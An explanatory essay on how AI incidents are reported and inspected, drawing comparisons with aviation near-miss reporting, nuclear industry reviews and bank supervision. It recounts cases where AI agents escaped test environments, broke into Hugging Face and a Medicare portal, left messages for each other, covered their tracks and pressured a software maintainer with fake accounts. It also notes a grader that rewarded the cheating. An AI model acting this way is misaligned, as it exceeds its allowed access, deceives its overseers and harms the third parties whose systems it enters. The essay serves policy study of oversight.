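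It is too late to restrict many existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. A developer that restricts its own tool delays an attacker only if the open-source tools are noticeably worse.

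The users may soon be AI agents rather than people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI agents to trade data and research services across institutions, and suggest that the agents may need reputations that others can verify cryptographically. Such reputations could make it much quicker to check credentials and record who received what than it would have been for flu researchers in 2012. But a good reputation shows only how an agent has behaved so far, and a single leak of a dangerous finding could do serious harm.

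## Can accidents and near misses be shared without full publicity?

On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA flight 514 for the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, while the plane was still 44 miles away and flying through cloud. The pilots took the clearance as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the runway. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

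Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They realised this after landing and told United's new internal safety programme, which promised not to punish anyone for reporting. United then warned its own pilots. According to NASA's *Half a Million Incident Reports Later* (2001), there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA and other airlines.

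The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, had heard about the problem before the accident, according to the official accident report (archived by the FAA, 2022). United had raised the near miss with FAA staff at Dulles but decided that it didn't need to recommend any changes. TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970 that pilots and controllers disagreed about what such clearances meant, and called the situation potentially disastrous. That December the FAA told controllers to guard against misunderstandings, but it cancelled the notice the following June.

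The FAA therefore had the general warning four years before the crash. United's report could have added the more persuasive fact that the confusion had nearly killed a planeload of people at a particular airport.

### Reports without names

In May 1975 the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report hazards. But it could fine pilots and suspend their licences, and witnesses at the accident hearing had said that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. AOPA, an American pilots' association, says the programme drew no reports in six months. The FAA then asked NASA, which does aviation research and cannot punish pilots, to run it instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

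Anyone who works in aviation can send NASA a safety report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and an analyst may call the sender for more detail. NASA removes everything that could identify the people or companies involved, returns the part of the form with the sender's name as a receipt, and destroys the original. It then adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

If the FAA later finds that the sender broke a rule, it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives four conditions for this protection:

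- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The aviation reporting system publishes mistakes without naming the people who made them. The American biosecurity board wanted nearly the opposite for the H5N1 papers, hoping to withhold the methods when the researchers' names were already known. Near misses are usually easier to share than dangerous biology because pilots can learn from an error without learning how to hurt anyone.

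By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one alert for every 278 reports. Many of the resulting fixes are small. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem. It says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

It is much harder to say how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but after flight 514 the FAA also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The number of reports doesn't help much either, because people choose whether to send one. A rise could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust NASA more. The individual fixes are better evidence, and so is the fact that people voluntarily sent more than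 100,000 reports in 2023.

### Davis-Besse, Three Mile Island and INPO

The nuclear industry also missed a warning. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water began escaping from the reactor. A misleading water-level reading led the operators to think the reactor had plenty, so they cut back the emergency pumps. They worked out the problem after about twenty minutes and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its fuel was not damaged.

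Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, saw that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. In February 1978 he wrote an internal memo proposing that the company tell its customers when operators could safely turn off the pumps. Some colleagues worried that his instructions would cause a different problem and passed the question to another manager, who did not treat it as urgent.

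The company still had not sent the advice on 28 March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the pumps. This time the reactor was at 97% power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half the fuel melted, although little radiation reached the public.

Babcock & Wilcox had no commercial reason to keep Dunn's advice from its own customers. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also knew about the Davis-Besse event. As with flight 514, some of the right people had the information, but nobody made sure that the operators who needed it got clear instructions.

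In December 1979 American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports of problems from every plant and sends the lessons to the others. About every two years it also sends a team that includes staff from other companies to review each plant. INPO gives the plant's owner a detailed report and a grade, neither of which the public sees. Chief executives hear one another's grades at private meetings, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the grades in setting premiums.

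INPO argues that plant staff will describe their weaknesses more frankly to visiting engineers if the answers won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees gave another reason the arrangement can work. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that one more serious accident anywhere could ruin them all, so each company had a reason to put pressure on the worst performers.

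INPO understood the problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, well, but its private criticism didn't have enough force until a public shutdown. It criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, and the owner made too few changes. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

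Meanwhile, people living near Peach Bottom could not read INPO's assessments of the plant. In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC to release INPO reports that the institute had shared voluntarily. After eight years of litigation, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could keep such material confidential if its owner did not normally publish it. The judges reasoned that companies would otherwise stop volunteering information.

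American reactors now have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they did in 1980. INPO probably contributed to this, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to separate their effects. Neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections prevented serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only the thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure.

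### OpenAI's late discoveries

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a missed warning much like Dunn's memo. In late May, one internal team had seen AI agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were. They repaired the affected system, the tests resumed, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

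Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, disclosed its involvement the next day, and published a full technical report in August. Outsiders could also learn from what OpenAI published about its repairs. When it announced that it had begun checking an agent's whole sequence of actions, Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that he inferred it had not done so before and that such checks should be standard.

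OpenAI was slower to disclose another episode. In early September, outside researchers reported that its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The pages were gone, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not told the public and promised a policy for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

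OpenAI published six safety incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later, its disclosure page listed 19. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September.

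In one of those four, a model got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct. That detail is useful to other developers because a grader that misses cheating can reward it and make it more likely. They can check their own graders for the same fault without knowing how the model got past the block.

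OpenAI did not name the government involved, so readers can't tell whether their own data was at risk. They also can't tell which cases OpenAI decided not to publish. NASA doesn't publish every report in full either, but it has no product to protect when it decides what to publish.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The clearest test of whether OpenAI warned people in time is a break-in at an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

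| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
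| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office learns of the breach |

The agency received the warning 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently had not noticed what its agent had done. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which was possible only because it had kept the records. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse, because the portal's flaw was still open and anyone else who found it could have used it.

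OpenAI eventually emailed an inbox for public reports of security flaws. The message offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but described the event as a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified. Staff handled it like any other tip. Australian officials then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, so OpenAI was not responsible for all of the delay.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on about 23 September that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The harm therefore seems to have been small, but nobody at the agency could have known that during the summer. OpenAI could have told the agency privately in August and kept the technical details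 from the public until the agency had fixed the flaw, as software researchers do.

### Who investigates?

Aviation treats accidents differently from near misses. NASA's promise of protection does not cover accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates them and explains them in public reports. Its report on flight 514 named the airline, printed what the pilots had said, and blamed the FAA for failing to act. The NTSB does not run air traffic control or regulate airlines, so it could criticise both freely.

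No equivalent board exists for AI. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers how the agents had worked together. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report.

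That statement is valuable because readers of a redacted report usually have to guess what is missing. The investigation's dates were a bigger limitation. The report lists its scope as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a narrower period, starting on 7 July. Both periods exclude the warning in late May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. A study of how agents behave can reasonably leave these out, but a study of why the company failed to stop them would need to include them.

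One reader who commented on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, by law if necessary. METR has also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. A law would help most with the choice of scope, since a company under investigation has a stake in which weeks the investigators examine.

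Government testers can have accidents too. In July the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test in which models were supposed to attack only simulated networks. The institute had turned on live internet access and switched off some safeguards. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

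In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which describes how it replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Other testers need to know this, since they might otherwise have relied on a clearer warning in the instructions. OpenAI published its own account, noting that only two of the 19 events the institute identified involved an OpenAI model. Both organisations had reputations to protect, but readers could at least compare their accounts.

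### What companies must report

The laws that require developers to publish safety documents also require them to report some incidents privately. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (whose duties begin in January 2027), and the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
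| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; loss of control or interference with weights that injures someone; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The developer does not have to publish the report |
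| EU code | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Nothing, unless an authority or the developer chooses to publish |

All three deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident or decides that it qualifies. A developer that monitors its agents poorly can therefore fail to notice an incident for months and still meet the deadline. If the EU code covered the Medicare case, its five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have required OpenAI to report the case by 17 August at the latest, but to European officials, not to Australia. None of the three rules generally requires a company to warn an organisation whose systems its model has broken into, although other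 laws may require this when personal data leaks.

The triggers also leave out many near misses. The Medicare breach injured nobody and probably fell outside California's definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki posts don't fit neatly into any of the EU's categories. United's near miss in 1974, the most useful warning anyone had, would not have met a test based on injury or damage.

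### Sharing between rivals

These warnings could help other AI companies at least as much as they help governments. In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had told the other two about an early case, all three could have checked whether their test environments were properly isolated.

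METR had given a general warning in May, when it published a report on AI agents used inside companies that drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks. Two months later OpenAI's agents did much the same thing on a larger scale. As with TWA's letter to the FAA, sharing a warning did not guarantee that anyone would fix the problem.

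The companies also have a private channel. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all four, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't see what the members exchange, so they can't tell whether it includes embarrassing accidents.

An AI version of INPO would face more resistance than the original did. In 1979 most American power companies had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by admitting weaknesses to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of an accident may reveal how a company trains its models. But like nuclear operators, AI developers can be harmed to some extent by one another's mistakes. After an OpenAI agent broke into a portal, Australia's government had a stronger case for AI safety legislation that would affect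 every developer.

Anonymity would also be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a safety report, thousands of pilots could have written it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of what a model could do might identify its maker. An AI reporting system could still protect individual researchers, who often see a problem before managers decide whether it counts as an incident.

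### Do subpoenas make companies more careful or more silent?

In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents, including some on safety incidents. Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The Next Web reported that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face hack.

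The FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that engineers could be less candid in incident reports if an agency can punish their company for what they write, because lawyers will want them to write less. That would be especially harmful in cases like the late-May warning, which was useful only if one team described it clearly to another.

But the FTC acts against deceptive as well as unfair practices, so hiding an incident is risky too, particularly for a company that advertises its safety. OpenAI added four cases to its public page in the same week that the FTC confirmed the subpoenas, so the inquiry had evidently not stopped it from publishing. Outsiders cannot see whether its employees have become more guarded in their internal reports.

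Much depends on what the FTC punishes. It could follow the FAA's example and be lenient with a company that promptly reports an unintended near miss, while pursuing companies that conceal one or mislead the public about it. It could still act when a model breaks into someone else's system, since aviation's protection does not cover accidents either. The reports would probably also have to go to a separate body, because pilots did not trust the FAA with their reports even after it asked for them.

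## Can outside inspectors stand in for publication?

An AI company that doesn't want to publish its evidence can show it to outside inspectors, who then tell the public what they concluded. This only works if the inspectors are free to report what they find, which the safety advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission were not in the 1950s.

### Reports the Atomic Energy Commission held back

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In June 1956 its advisers examined plans for Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, and concluded that nobody yet had enough information to be confident it would be safe there. The Commission approved construction two months later and kept the advisers' report from the public. A dissenting commissioner had already told Congress about the report, and in 1957 Congress passed a law that made the advisers'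 reports on new reactors public. Part of Fermi 1's core melted in 1966, though hardly any radiation escaped.

The law didn't cover the Commission's own studies. In 1957 the Commission published an estimate that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people. By 1964 utilities were planning much bigger reactors, so the Commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the figures. Brookhaven's scientists calculated that the worst case could kill as many as 45,000. In 1965 the Commission decided not to publish the update. It told its congressional oversight committee that the damage could be substantially greater than in the 1957 study, but released the working papers only in 1973, under threat of a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

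The Commission had a respectable reason to hesitate. Brookhaven could estimate the effects of such an accident but not its probability, and readers might have mistaken an extreme case for a forecast. But outside engineers could have argued about the assumptions if they had seen them. While the study remained unpublished, American utilities ordered more than a hundred reactors. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave licensing to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

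### Bank examiners

AI companies prefer a different precedent, bank supervision. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and finds the comparison unconvincing.

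American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. The examiners can inspect any record, and the bank can't send them away. They grade the bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as its capital and management. If they find serious problems, their agency can fine the bank, remove its managers or order it to change its practices.

Regulators keep banks' grades and most criticisms confidential, and a bank that reveals its own grade breaks the law. Regulators fear that publishing a bad grade could start a run, in which customers worried that the bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

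Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's own review found that examiners had 31 unresolved criticisms of the bank, about three times as many as for similar banks, but were slow to force it to act. Customers could not read these criticisms, but they could read the bank's published accounts, which disclosed large losses on its bonds, and some investors had spotted the danger there.

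Bank examinations supplement publication. Banks must publish audited accounts and detailed quarterly figures, and regulators publish their formal enforcement orders. Deposit insurance also protects most customers if examiners miss something. An AI company that offers inspection instead of publication copies only part of this arrangement. It also has a different reason for confidentiality, which is mainly to protect against rivals and criminals rather than to prevent a run.

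### METR's questionnaire

The broadest inspection of AI companies so far led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could publish. In the public report, METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

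The companies saw that version a week before publication and had no right to approve it. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish.

Any company could leave the exercise at any point before it approved its information for publication, and METR would not tell anyone. These four stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth dropped out. Researchers could count the missing antidepressant trials because they had a full list of trials, but nobody keeps a full list of AI inspections.

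METR openly described its compromises. It flagged redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it often chose not to contest them. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, as most careful writers would. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is harder to defend because a customer or a regulator would want to know which company was the most careless.

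In July, Ajeya Cotra, who helped run the exercise at METR, described its limits in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026). Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk that models would act against their developers' wishes. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read (all four companies answered no), but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff looked over the answers. For months only a few people at METR could see all the information and discuss it, and when a wider group of experts joined in, they raised many new considerations.

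A questionnaire also works badly for finding dangers nobody has thought of. Emilio Segrè had to visit Oak Ridge to find out how its workers were handling uranium.

### Moving the inspectors in

Evaluators who work inside a company can look around as Segrè did. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

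The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the negotiators had discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person pointed out that the facts a company most wants to protect are often the ones evaluators need to judge its models.

These fears are reasonable. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to some publicly available models, and later probed its systems, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It sorts confidential information into six levels (METR, 2026), and only a small group can see the most restricted. This protects the companies, but fewer METR staff can then catch a colleague's mistake.

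Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun working with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them equipment and office space. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require what it describes as narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

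Anthropic's loss of its veto was a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR (2026) disclosed that when it summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the model's system card in September, Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it.

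OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. METR now works inside both companies, so if either adopted the ban that Reuters described, the ban can apply only to individual evaluators.

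| | Bank examiners | Frontier Risk Report | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any record | Internal models and answers to set questions | Close to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Regulators keep most findings confidential | Companies could remove any non-public fact | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
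| Veto or delay | The bank has no veto | No veto, but a company could leave silently | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Payment | Fees or public institutions | METR takes no cash from AI companies | No cash, but free use of models | METR takes no cash |
| Power to compel | Yes, by law | None | None | None |

Whether a company pays its inspector matters less than whether it can end the arrangement. American national banks pay compulsory fees for their own supervision, and they can't withhold them over a bad grade. But they have sometimes been able to change supervisors. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being gentler and which Congress abolished after the financial crisis. AI companies can choose and dismiss their evaluators, whether or not they pay them.

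### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an unusually deep investigation. METR examined how much faster the company is improving its models than before, and how much of the change comes from using AI to do the research. If models help to build better models, progress could keep accelerating, and people outside the company would have less time to prepare for each new model.

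METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who worked from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they saw scores for models Anthropic had never released, but neither requested nor received access to the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

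Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is a score that combines many tests of ability. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A calculation that included other developers' models gave 1.4. On this evidence alone, a sceptic could reasonably believe the pace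 had barely changed.

METR was more confident partly because it had seen evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of how quickly training methods were improving, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could still publish a table of what it had and hadn't been able to discuss. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

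METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can check very little of that guess, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

Cotra, who did not work on this assessment or see the missing evidence, tried to work out what the public estimate implied. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from the fact that models improve through more computing power and through better methods. METR was confident that computing power had not been growing faster than before, so better methods had to supply all the extra progress. If they previously supplied a share s of it, then for overall progress to double, methods must now be improving faster by a factor of:

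1 + 1/s

The factor is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that it matters as much as their labour. If so, labour must rise by the square of the factor. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now, because they use up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic staff who voted in informal polls gave an average of about 12.

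The match is interesting, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Cotra's answer also depends heavily on how much a shortage of computing power holds researchers back. Anthropic had data on bottlenecks that might have helped settle this, but it redacted the details.

### Were the redactions justified?

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he also called the redacted details commercially sensitive.

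McCandlish has a good argument for hiding whatever would show a rival which methods work. If AI development is already dangerously fast, publishing ways to speed it up would work against safety. But rivals can already learn from the published conclusion that using AI heavily in research pays off, much as OpenAI learned from the Navier–Stokes rumour that the problem might be within reach. The redactions protect the details of how to do it. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic removed only those details, and commercial sensitivity would be grounds for removing much more.

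Anthropic also cancelled a check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It cancelled midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. It may have had an ordinary business reason, since it had listed computing information as commercially sensitive in October, but a bank examiner would have finished the check anyway.

METR also disclosed a conflict of interest on its own team. One member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. No similar rule applies to AI evaluators, and evaluation organizations and AI companies hire many of the same people.

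### Two versions of a risk report

Inspectors are especially useful when a company has written both a private and a public version of the same document, because an inspector who has read both can warn the public if the redacted version is misleading. In 2025, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

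Inspectors can also correct ordinary errors. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its own staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and question wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, and called the evidence in the report inadequate. It published its original review alongside one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended the original.

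In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

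The public sentence may have been accurate, but it left out the doubt about an important number. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

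That review also came out on 5 November. Shortly before, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed. METR's criticism may have contributed, but so may the risk of lawsuits, which a company preparing to sell shares can face if it misleads investors. It is hard to tell which mattered more, or whether Anthropic's forecasts had changed.

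### Should inspectors publish their evidence?

Anthropic presents inspection as a way to be accountable without publishing information that would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators see nearly everything, and the public receives their reasoned conclusions and some of the evidence. This seems much better than publication or silence for a fact such as how to get around a safeguard.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their conclusions. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, so she thinks investigators should spend less effort on verifying them and more on producing new evidence, as scientists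 do. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

Her most practical argument is that rival companies would learn from publication. Competitors face social and legal difficulties in exchanging detailed safety information privately, so they mostly learn about one another's methods from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for them to copy those methods. Publication would also involve outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Finally, it would let other experts see which evaluators did good work, whereas a company can hire a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing if evaluators publish only a verdict.

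The November assessment falls well short of this standard. Cotra acknowledges that it leaves out METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Her own work is not fully open either. The team she worked with to investigate the Hugging Face incident published its methods but not the prompts it used to analyse the records.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Others can repeat a test only if they know how the evaluator ran it.

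Ideally, Cotra would go much further. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed an agreement between the United States and China under which everyone could see nearly everything that any AI researcher could see, including training code and designs. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. Investigators would no longer have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and experts at rival companies could spot a broken rule almost immediately.

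Cotra calls this a very tall order. Companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Anyone with enough chips could also use the published methods to train a powerful model, so the plan would be reckless unless governments controlled large-scale training as well. It could fail if one laboratory kept a secret, much as Szilard's 1939 pact would have failed if one laboratory had published. Cotra treats the plan mainly as an ideal for judging more limited inspections, including METR's.

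### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges rejects the comparison with bank examiners. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a company would not be allowed to audit it. METR also has only about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

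METR's funding is less clear-cut. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the organisation from which METR split off, and later funded a programme at the research institute RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected METR to receive the money, but admits having no proof. METR has other sources too, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

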